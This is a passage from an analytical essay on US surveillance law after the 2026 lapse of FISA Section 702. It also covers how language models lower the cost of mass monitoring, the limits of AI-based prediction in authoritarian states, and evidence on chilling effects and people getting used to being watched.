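The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, as McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). According to the official fact sheet, Section 702 supplies 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 53 per cent of that on China. The oversight board's view is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because six months after finding the phone records nearly useless, it reported that Section 702 had been valuable in fighting terrorism.

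Searching for Americans can also protect them. In 2025 the FBI used at least 786 search terms mainly to protect the person or organisation concerned, for example a company that foreign hackers might be attacking. A warrant would not suit such a search well, because nobody suspects the victim of anything. ODNI adds that a search may clear someone who merely shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist, sparing them a longer investigation.

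The legal argument for these searches is that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them to an FBI tax fraud investigation, in which agents need no warrant to get a suspect's returns from the tax authorities. It notes that the FISA court has held four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that these searches do need their own constitutional justification, and a trial judge later found in the same case that the FBI should have had a warrant. The tax comparison is also weak, because federal law generally requires a judge's order before investigators of non-tax crimes can see returns.

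Schneier and Cohn complain that the national security agencies have never fully analysed the costs and benefits of mass surveillance, or shown that it stopped attacks they could not have prevented otherwise. They also say the agencies' examples of success regularly fail under scrutiny. This objection is stronger against the phone records programme than against Section 702, whose collection starts from chosen targets and which the board did find useful. But it does apply to the 60 per cent figure, which measures how often the briefing draws on Section 702, because a briefing may cite a source for something that other sources also reported or that changed no decision.

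The figure has even less bearing on the proposed warrant. A warrant rule would affect only searches for Americans, not the collection from foreign targets. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches last year. More than half concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and in some of these agents might well have been able to show probable cause. The agencies could make their case by publishing how many useful searches would not have met that standard. Until they do, the public has little evidence of how much a warrant rule would hinder the agencies' work, though it has good evidence that Section 702 as a whole matters.

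### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent. The 2024 act extended it for two years, and when lawmakers could not agree on a warrant rule in 2026, they passed several short extensions. By early June a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it under Pulte because they feared he would turn intelligence against political opponents. A Senate vote to extend the program failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026), and the law lapsed a week later.

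The 2008 law that created Section 702 also set the date of its automatic repeal, but collection did not stop on that date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any order, authorisation or directive in force until it expires by its own terms. The court had approved a new one-year certification in March, so orders to companies under it remain binding until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the repeal.

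Companies could challenge the orders, but they would probably lose. The transition clause preserves the companies' legal protection as well as their duties, and in 2008 the court upheld a similar clause in an earlier law. McDaniel reports that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could have avoided.

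Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after March. It may also seek another legal basis for surveillance. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A programme based on the president's authority alone, as the collection of phone records was in 2001, could have fewer safeguards than the law it replaced.

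The politics changed again after the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July to replace Pulte. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director warned Congress in writing that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January.

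Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said openly that he expects the next Congress, which his party will control, to pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge for *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. On 12 November, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. The matter was still unresolved in early December.

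### What expiry dates achieve

The sunset clause has so far failed to end the surveillance power. The government renewed its certification three months before the law expired, and by renewing every spring it can ensure that the certification has most of a year left whenever the law lapses. An expiry date for the law does little unless the orders made under it expire at the same time.

Yet the delay probably made the lapse easier to accept. Givens's imagined legislator, who fears being blamed for an attack, has less to fear while the wiretaps continue. The deadline also gave Congress leverage over an appointment. Trump named Clayton as the permanent director on 11 June, the day before the law expired, though he kept Pulte on for a while. Democrats could withhold their support only because the law needed renewing, although nobody designed the sunset clause to influence who runs the intelligence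 agencies.

One lapse is too little evidence to generalize from. Legal scholars have mostly studied sunset clauses one law at a time, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how often surveillance powers survive them. The main American sunset dates since 2001 are few enough to list.

| Deadline | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Sixteen Patriot Act powers | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 |
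| February 2008 | Forerunner of Section 702 | Lapsed, and Section 702 replaced it in July |
| 2009–2011 | Section 215 and two others | Renewed several times with little change |
| End of 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed for five years |
| June 2015 | Section 215 and two others | Lapsed for about two days, then returned without bulk collection |
| January 2018 | Section 702 | Renewed for six years with new rules on searches |
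| March 2020 | Section 215 and two others | Lapsed |
| End of 2023 | Section 702 | Extended for four months through a defence bill |
| April 2024 | Section 702 | Renewed for two years, with new limits and a wider scope |
| June 2026 | Section 702 | Lapsed, with collection continuing |

Four of these ten deadlines ended in a lapse, more than we would expect from a ratchet. But one lapse lasted two days and another ended with a fuller law. Only the 2020 lapse has lasted. It returned Section 215 to a narrower version from before 2001, though the FBI could still use the broader power in investigations it had already begun. By then the NSA had abandoned the reduced phone records programme, and the lapse may have lasted because the agencies no longer needed the power very much.

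Similarly, Canada's parliament let two anti-terrorism powers expire in 2007, when hardly anyone had used them, and a later parliament brought them back in 2013.

Expiry dates have a better record of forcing changes. Congress restricted surveillance in 2015, 2018 and 2024, each time because it had to vote on a renewal. It has had no regular occasion to review the 14 powers it made permanent in 2006. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of expiry dates, since Congress tends to put them on powers that people already object to, and the 2015 reforms owed at least as much to Snowden's disclosures as to the deadline. Still, without a deadline, many of the limits on FBI searches would probably have remained internal policy, which a director can change. Expiry dates are less effective when leaders put a renewal into a defence bill that few members dare to vote against, as they did in 2023.

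### The oversight board and an overdue ruling

Congress needs good information to vote well on renewal, and the oversight board had been an important source of it. The board has seats for five members from both parties. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, one of whom was about to leave anyway. Congress did not change the board's powers, but the one remaining member, a Republican, could not open or close projects alone. The Record reports that staff could continue work that members had already approved.

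A federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled in May 2025 that two of the dismissals were illegal, as Nextgov reported in *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, and the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a similar one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, despite a statute requiring cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The appeal in the board members' case was still pending in November. Their chances look poor because, unlike the commission's statute, the law that set up their board does not expressly protect them from dismissal.

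A board that reviews the president's own intelligence agencies is of little use if he can empty it whenever he dislikes its findings. He does have an argument for the power to dismiss its members, since voters elect him to run the executive branch and cannot remove an official he cannot dismiss. In September 2025 the depleted board still issued a report, which found that the agencies had updated their privacy policies as a presidential order required. The finding may well be right, but it would carry more weight from a board with members of both parties.

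In 2024, Congress added another safeguard by giving officials 180 days to review the FISA court's important rulings for release. The deadline appeared to work in 2025, when officials published that year's main ruling on Section 702 after 178 days. The March 2026 ruling allows collection to continue, and in April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its publication within 15 days. It was still secret in late November, 72 days past the deadline, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for its release, as Rijo reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026). Officials may have good reasons for the delay. But nothing happens automatically when they miss the deadline, so it is not a tripwire, and it has not made public a ruling that matters a great deal to this year's debate.

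### Buying data instead of demanding it

Even a strict warrant rule for Section 702 would not stop agencies from buying information about Americans from data brokers. Brokers collect this information from phone apps, advertisers and other companies, and it can include a phone's location history. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand location history from a phone company, but government lawyers have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data an agency buys on the open market. Schneier and Cohn report that FBI director Kash Patel has confirmed to Congress that the Bureau buys information on Americans from brokers and intends to continue.

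An agency can sometimes avoid the warrant requirement by buying data from brokers, which weakens the safeguard without any change to surveillance law. The amount of data brokers hold also grows for commercial reasons unrelated to security, and language models make that data cheaper to search.

Defenders reply that it would be strange to forbid detectives to buy data that any advertiser or foreign intelligence service can buy. The comparison is partly reasonable, and it also supports restricting the brokers. But limits on searches exist mainly because the state can arrest people, which advertisers cannot do.

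The coalition that opposes a quick renewal of Section 702 also wants Congress to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed a bill to do this in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. No sunset clause applies to these purchases, so Congress has no deadline for revisiting them.

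## What AI changes in the cost and reach of monitoring

Until recently, labour limited what secret police could monitor, as did any legal limits, because somebody had to read each letter and listen to each call. By 1988 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes the second figure to research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, which raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. East Germany had 16 million people, so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 of them, or one employee or collaborator for every 57.

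Even this workforce had to be selective. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at all 15 of the country's sorting offices and filtered the post by set instructions. From the 1970s they increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, but a person still had to read what was inside. In the 1950s the ministry hoped to monitor every telephone and radio link in the country. When telephone traffic between the two German states expanded in the early 1970s, orders for taps rose sharply, and someone had to listen to each one.

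Finding records was also slow. The surviving records include about 111 kilometres of documents, and the file cards came from some 5,700 separate indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives*. An officer who wanted everything on one person had to know which indexes to search.

### The price of reading everyone's messages

If the same 16 million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 12 words, each person writes 600 words a day. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The 600 words come to about 800 tokens, and instructions to the model might add 200 per person. The model would then read 16 billion tokens a day, and it would write 1.6 billion if it summarized each person's day in 100 tokens.

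This estimate uses round prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, because list prices vary widely between models and change often. At those prices, reading costs $16,000 a day and writing costs $8,000. The total of $24,000 a day comes to about $8.8 million a year, or 55 cents per person.

A human reader might need three minutes to read a person's messages and two to write the summary. Covering everyone would take about 167,000 eight-hour shifts a day, nearly twice the Stasi's entire full-time staff. At $100 a shift, human readers would cost about 700 times as much as the model. Even if the model's prices were ten times higher and there were ten times as much text, to allow for phone calls, the model would cost about $1.4 million a day, less than a seventieth of what human readers would cost for the same text.

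The calculation leaves out the cost of storing the messages, paying people to act on the results, and obtaining the messages in the first place, which is difficult when an app encrypts them between the two phones. The state would also probably run a model on its own computers, so list prices are only a rough guide. But reading the messages, which used to be impossible, is now among the cheapest parts of the work.

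Democracies ran into the same limit. James Ball, who worked on The Guardian's reporting of the Snowden documents, recalls that the NSA wanted to "collect it all" but collected more than it could analyse. He makes a similar point about London, where cameras are everywhere but hardly anyone watches the recordings. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology for all-pervasive surveillance already exists, so whether it happens now depends on policy and budgets.

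### From a recording to a name

Suppose an agency has a recorded call in which a woman offers a friend a lift into town on Saturday, posts from an anonymous account that mocks the mayor, and phone location data it bought. An analyst might once have needed days to discover that all three concerned the same person, and would have needed a reason to start looking.

Software first turns a phone call into text. The NSA once recorded virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Human listeners could have heard only a small fraction of those calls, but software can transcribe them all, and text is much easier to store and search than sound.

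Language models can also identify the person behind an anonymous account from what they write and how they write it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of interviews after researchers had removed the identifying details.

The agency can then link the account to the call and the phone's movements. Older systems could link records too, but they mostly relied on a shared identifier such as a telephone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can extract facts directly from unsorted reports, transcripts and posts. It can then write a page on the woman's friends, habits and probable politics. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually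 innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

AI also lets an analyst search in ordinary language. A traditional search engine records which documents contain each word. A newer kind uses a model to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the question in the same way, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. An analyst who asks who is going to Saturday's protest may therefore find a woman's message offering a lift, even though she never used the word "protest".

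The Stasi usually needed a suspect before it could assemble a file. With AI tools, an agency can start with an opinion and search for everyone who seems to hold it.

An error at any step carries into the later ones. If five steps are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77 per cent of the time. The system might, for example, flag a woman who was only offering someone a lift to the dentist. An analyst could check, but people tend to trust confident output from a machine, and the analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a true warning than for acting on a false one.

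### What the agencies are known to use

Much less is known about what intelligence agencies do with these tools. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, pieces together an account from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. The firmest evidence comes from the agencies themselves. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their services used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in a mass of data.

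Britain's spy agencies have also lobbied to relax what they called "burdensome" limits on training AI with large sets of personal data, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training*. Parliament had introduced some of those limits in 2016, after Snowden's disclosures. Relaxing them because they are inconvenient would be a safeguard rollback like Sweden's.

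The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would supply AI for its classified networks. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on those networks under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" instead. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to bar it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued.

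Officials said that no extra restriction was necessary because the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the government's definition excludes data it buys from brokers and Americans' messages that it collects while targeting foreigners. The military has reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Restore the Fourth's *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* makes the same objection to the companies' own promises, since a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" changes little if the customer doesn't think its work fits that description.

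The two Just Security essays come from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, and they mostly describe what agencies could do. They cite no confirmed case of an American agency using a language model to look for the government's critics. The nearest reported example concerns foreigners. In early 2025 the US government was reportedly using AI to review the social media accounts of students on visas, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", and to cancel the visas of those it thought supported Hamas. If the reports are accurate, the programme screened a whole population of students by their opinions, which would previously have required a great many readers.

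### Rules that assume a human reader

Most limits on intelligence agencies date from when people had to read the collected material themselves. American agencies, for example, must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds that it serves an intelligence purpose. The deadline worked partly because staff could never review most of what they collected. A model can review all of it and draft a plausible reason for keeping each item. The official still has to sign, but is unlikely to read 50,000 well-written justifications closely.

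Agencies also replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask for it, and the agency records the request. A model that processes several reports together may identify USP1 from context, without a request or any record that someone learned the name.

The extra limits on searches for Americans have a similar weakness, because they apply only when an analyst enters a term that identifies someone. An analyst could ask who is organising a protest without entering such a term, even though the answer may identify people. The FBI's published count of search terms for Americans, which fell steeply after 2022, would not include such a question. There is no public evidence that the FBI searches this way, but the count could stay low if it did.

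The FISA court has reasoned about automation more carefully than critics sometimes acknowledge. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, describes two decisions. In 2023 the court let the NSA treat machine sorting and labelling of messages as "processing", which falls outside the search rules. The exemption ends if the system shows information to a person or uses it, such as by adding someone to a no-fly list. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but returns nothing until an analyst runs a search. The agencies have blacked out the technical details, so the note can only infer that these tools resemble a search engine built on a language model.

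The court found that machine processing intrudes less than human review and may protect privacy. This argument is serious because a computer can scan a million emails and discard them without revealing their contents to anyone, and a system that narrows the pile before anyone looks may expose fewer innocent people to an analyst's scrutiny. The note goes further and holds that information inside an automated system is inert until somebody can observe it or its effects.

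But the argument is weaker when the system draws conclusions as well as sorting. A filing cabinet and a stack of finished political profiles are equally inert while nobody opens them, but a new government could misuse the profiles within an hour. The Dutch population register was inert in this sense until 1940. Requiring a human to start each search is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because one person can now cover everybody with a single search.

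The executive branch's own rules for AI have proved easy to remove. President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security in 2024. The Trump administration rescinded it in June 2026, replaced it with a shorter commitment to civil liberties, and promised a detailed framework for September.

### Whether it makes control easier

Better monitoring tools do not necessarily make populations more obedient. However, the best-known study of the effect found that fewer people protest once public security agencies add AI software to their cameras (Olvera, 2024, *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*). "AI-tocracy", by the economist Martin Beraja and co-authors, examined Chinese purchases of facial recognition and subsequent unrest. Beraja explains that the software gives governments some of the deterrent effect of a patrol without the cost of employing one. Autocracies may therefore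 "end up looking less violent", because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments tend to buy the software after unrest. Protests often die down on their own, so anyone who simply compares protest levels before and after the purchase would attribute the whole decline to the cameras. The cameras may also deter protest partly through their reputation. Steven Feldstein, a researcher who has interviewed security officials in many countries, found that agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do. He also noted that agencies often fail to share data, so a system may perform worse than advertised.

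In Beraja's data on imports, weak democracies that imported surveillance AI became less democratic, whether the supplier was Chinese or American, while mature democracies did not, even when they bought it from China. Olvera cautions that one cannot tell from the figures whether the technology weakened those democracies or whether leaders who were already weakening them chose to buy it. Either way, a large purchase of such systems in a fragile democracy deserves more attention than the same purchase in a stable one.

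*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and later added digital tools to it. The paper plausibly argues that a government without such a network could not have copied the system from scratch, but can now buy important parts ready-made. Once that government has connected cameras to a national identity database, a later one may find them hard to remove.

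### Xinjiang

China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the strongest evidence that these systems can serve repression on a huge scale. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects many kinds of data and applies simple rules to decide whom to detain. Carrozza and colleagues describe a system that combines biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores.

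Each layer of the system depends on the one beneath it. Officials and police stations were already involved in people's daily lives. Digital collection gave them a continuous supply of facts about people's bodies, phones and movements. Merging those facts let the authorities apply the same test to everyone, and officers used the resulting scores to decide whom to visit. Only the scoring needs anything like AI, and simple rules can do much of it. A crude rule becomes powerful when the police can apply it to a whole population and are willing to detain anyone it flags.

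The government had already decided to treat an ethnic group in Xinjiang as suspect, and the platform helped it carry out that decision thoroughly. A less accurate platform might have worked nearly as well, so Xinjiang is not mainly an example of clever prediction.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Some political scientists think the fear of AI-enabled control is overdone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold, a score above which it flags a person as a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, whose anger may create new opponents, while raising it flags fewer innocent people but misses more real opponents.

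Because plotters are rare, even an accurate detection system will mostly flag innocent people. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people with 1,000 plotters, a system that detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would catch 990 plotters and flag 99,990 innocent people. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Stricter settings would change the mix of missed plotters and false flags.

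| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

More processing power can change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of it can. A better model can lower both kinds of error at once, and AI makes it practical to check flagged people a second time. If the police ran every flagged person in the first row through another test with the same error rates, about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain, and roughly half the flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and a second model that reads the same messages may well flag the same jokes as threats.

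Their other reasons are harder to address with better technology. People change their behaviour once they know what the system detects. Chinese protesters in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. Language models are better than keyword filters at recognising hints, so some of these tricks will stop working, but new ones will appear. Officials also distort the data. Local governments have reason to hide incidents when ordered to show stability, and to invent them when ordered to show vigilance.

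These predictions are also hard to test. If a model flags a man as a future attacker and he never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something stopped him. A regime may therefore believe its false alarm rate is 1 per cent when it is 5 per cent. In the imagined country, a 5 per cent rate would mean that half a million innocent people were flagged.

Recent protests fit this sceptical view fairly well. Carrozza and colleagues note that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital controls have tightened. In Iran, women kept going without headscarves despite street cameras used to detect them, and in January 2026 huge crowds protested in all 31 provinces. The Stasi was also close to its largest when East Germans brought down the government it served.

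But counting protests is a limited test. Many Chinese protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and a government can tolerate those while preventing anyone from building a national opposition. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the cameras.

### A regime that accepts the errors

Choosing the threshold is a dilemma only for a government that minds making mistakes, and how much it minds depends largely on what happens to the people it flags. Stopping 100,000 people from buying a train ticket for a week costs almost nothing, while detaining them takes prisons, guards and a readiness to face their families.

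Officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly used a penalty of this kind in 2022. During the pandemic, a health code on people's phones turned red if they were supposed to stay at home. When customers of several rural banks planned to travel and protest over their frozen savings, local officials turned their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this among the system's failures because it destroyed trust in the codes. But repurposing the codes required no prediction, since the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is far more reliable at finding a known person than at picking an unknown plotter out of millions. A government that wants to stop a known opponent therefore largely avoids the threshold problem.

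Monitoring also deters people despite many false alarms. In the first row of the table, 99 per cent of the people flagged are innocent, which is too many for a detective to work with. But a person who plots has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 1 per cent for a person who obeys, so obeying is still safer. The incentive to obey weakens only when punishment becomes so common or so arbitrary that obeying offers little protection.

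False alarms restrain a ruler most when they affect people whose support the ruler needs. China's zero-covid controls fell on nearly everyone, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks of the nationwide protests of November 2022, though it also detained some of the protesters. In Xinjiang the burden fell mainly on a minority with little influence over the rest of the country, and the authorities had far less reason to worry about a backlash.

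When its cameras failed to keep people at home in January 2026, Iran's government used live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

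## How people get used to being watched, and what it does to them

Monitoring is much easier for a government when people adjust to it without force. Writers on surveillance often call this adjustment normalization, but the word covers three different things. People may stop noticing the monitoring, come to approve of it, or stay opposed but give up resisting.

Suppose a woman changes trains every morning under a camera with facial recognition. In the first week she looks up at it, but a year later she no longer does. She may have forgotten the camera, decided that it makes the platform safer, or concluded that she has no other way to get to work. A researcher could find out which by reminding her of the camera, asking her opinion anonymously, and offering her an equally quick route without cameras.

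| Her state of mind | After a reminder | In an untraceable survey | Offered another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped noticing | Becomes more careful | Could answer either way | May switch |
| Approves | Changes little | Supports the camera | Stays |
| Has given up | Changes little, as she never forgot | Opposes the camera | Switches |

Approval of surveillance is not necessarily a cause for concern, since people have good reason to support a camera that catches thieves and is not misused. But most surveys ask only for an opinion, and people may not feel free to give an honest one. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports that 60.6 per cent of people in China say the government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor all emails and other online information, compared with 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan. Self-censorship also seems to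 be more common in China. Karpa suggests that approving of surveillance may be a way of coping with it, and some respondents may have given the safe answer.

People who approve of surveillance may also hold back from speaking. The magazine *Reason* described an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University in which people who thought government surveillance necessary were less likely to comment online, even when they believed most others shared their opinion. Resignation to being watched is harder to document. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, reviews earlier studies, including a small Dutch and American survey in which younger people would not change their habits because they depended on their phones.

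Mamulashvili argues that the pandemic wore people down, so that each emergency lowered resistance to the next. The best-known survey evidence points partly the other way. The economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the pandemic and found that willingness to give up civil liberties gradually fell, then levelled off. People more exposed to health risks were more willing, which fits the idea that acceptance depends on the threat. But the researchers questioned different people each time and stopped while the pandemic was still going on, so the surveys cannot show whether someone who accepted a health app in 2020 minded a police camera less in 2024.

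### When the law follows habit

In the United States, getting used to monitoring can also reduce people's legal protection against it. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about an FBI microphone on a telephone booth, Justice John Harlan proposed a test that courts still use. It requires that a person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable. If either condition fails, police can generally watch without a warrant.

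Taken literally, the legal test of whether people reasonably expect privacy is circular, because government surveillance lowers that expectation and so permits more surveillance. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that officials could then abolish the expectation by announcing on television every half hour that everyone was under surveillance. Companies can unintentionally have the same effect by selling surveillance devices to the public. In 2001 the Supreme Court required a warrant for scanning a house with a thermal imager, partly because the public did not generally use such devices, but anyone can now buy one that plugs into a phone.

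The Court has an answer to Amsterdam. In the 1979 case that let police record dialled numbers, it said that if the government had conditioned people to expect no privacy, judges should ask what people are entitled to expect. In 2018 it also protected phone location records, even though most phone users know their phone company has them. This avoids the circular reasoning, but only by letting judges decide what is reasonable, and judges get used to new technology too.

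Another reply is that people's expectations of privacy don't follow the law very closely. The legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Expectations of privacy rose slightly among people who had heard of the ruling, but the rise had disappeared a year later. This is good evidence against a quick circle, in which court rulings change the expectations that later rulings rely on. It is much weaker evidence against a slow one, in which people lose an expectation over twenty years of carrying a phone.

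People who have not got used to monitoring face a different legal obstacle, which Penney (2016) recounts in *Chilling Effects*. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's files on civilians because the plaintiffs, who said the files deterred them from speaking, had shown only a "subjective" chill and no specific harm. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance on similar grounds and called such injuries self-inflicted. The Court had some reason for caution, since otherwise anyone who felt uneasy about a programme could sue. But under these rulings, people who still expect privacy and keep quiet out of fear may be unable to sue, even though they may lose their right to privacy if they stop expecting it.

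### Reading about terrorism after June 2013

Penney tried to supply the missing evidence of harm by counting monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords in a Homeland Security document. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the Snowden disclosures of June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

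A simple average ignores any existing trend, so Penney fitted one line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at the time of the disclosures. The gap was 995,085 views, a drop of over 30 per cent. However, fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and views went from rising by 41,421 a month before the disclosures to falling by 26,092 a month afterwards.

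Removing the Hamas article is defensible, but the finding of a lasting effect depends on that choice. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly. The episode also suggests that people with a strong enough reason to read about Hamas did so despite any fear they felt.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, which leaves about 10 percentage points that could be due to the disclosures. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others that should not have worried anyone. In the most careful version, views of the sensitive articles fell by 25 per cent. Views of articles on security agencies fell by 7 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, and views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, hardly changed.

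This makes a chilling effect likely, though its size is uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the fall. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that combined counts of mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015, so a move to phones might explain some of the later decline. That move should have affected the comparison articles too, unless people interested in terrorism switched to phones faster.

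The effect may also have been short-lived. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, but that the searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. People may have forgotten about the NSA, or they may have noticed that nobody was getting into trouble for a search and stopped worrying.

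### Counties with more informers

Evidence from East Germany covers a much longer period. In the 1980s, the Stasi's active informers made up 0.12 per cent of the population in the least watched county and 1.03 per cent in the most watched. The Stasi chose where to recruit, so comparing all the counties directly would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office set its own strategy, while Berlin decided almost everything else, so these neighbours should have differed mainly in how many informers they had. To further isolate the effect of district strategy, the paper predicts each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district.

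They then used a long-running household survey to follow people according to where they had lived in 1989. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, or about 0.14 percentage points, had these effects after reunification:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Down by about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Down by 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income | Down by 84 euros |
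| Share of time unemployed | Up by 1.4 percentage points |

People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics immediately after reunification, but the differences in income and unemployment became clear only by the mid-1990s. This timing fits the economists' explanation that damaged trust later held people back at work.

The result depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, those with more informers had slightly more trust, and the relationship turned negative only when the economists compared neighbouring counties across district borders. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people trusted one another. That is plausible, and their tests found no sharp differences in industry, population or earlier political unrest at the borders. The negative result still depends on the assumption that no other difference between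 districts mattered.

The study's findings also may not apply to AI monitoring. Stasi informers were friends, colleagues and neighbours, so people who discovered them learned that someone close might betray them. A model that reads messages may damage trust in the state or the phone company without making people suspicious of their neighbours.

### Experiments on speech

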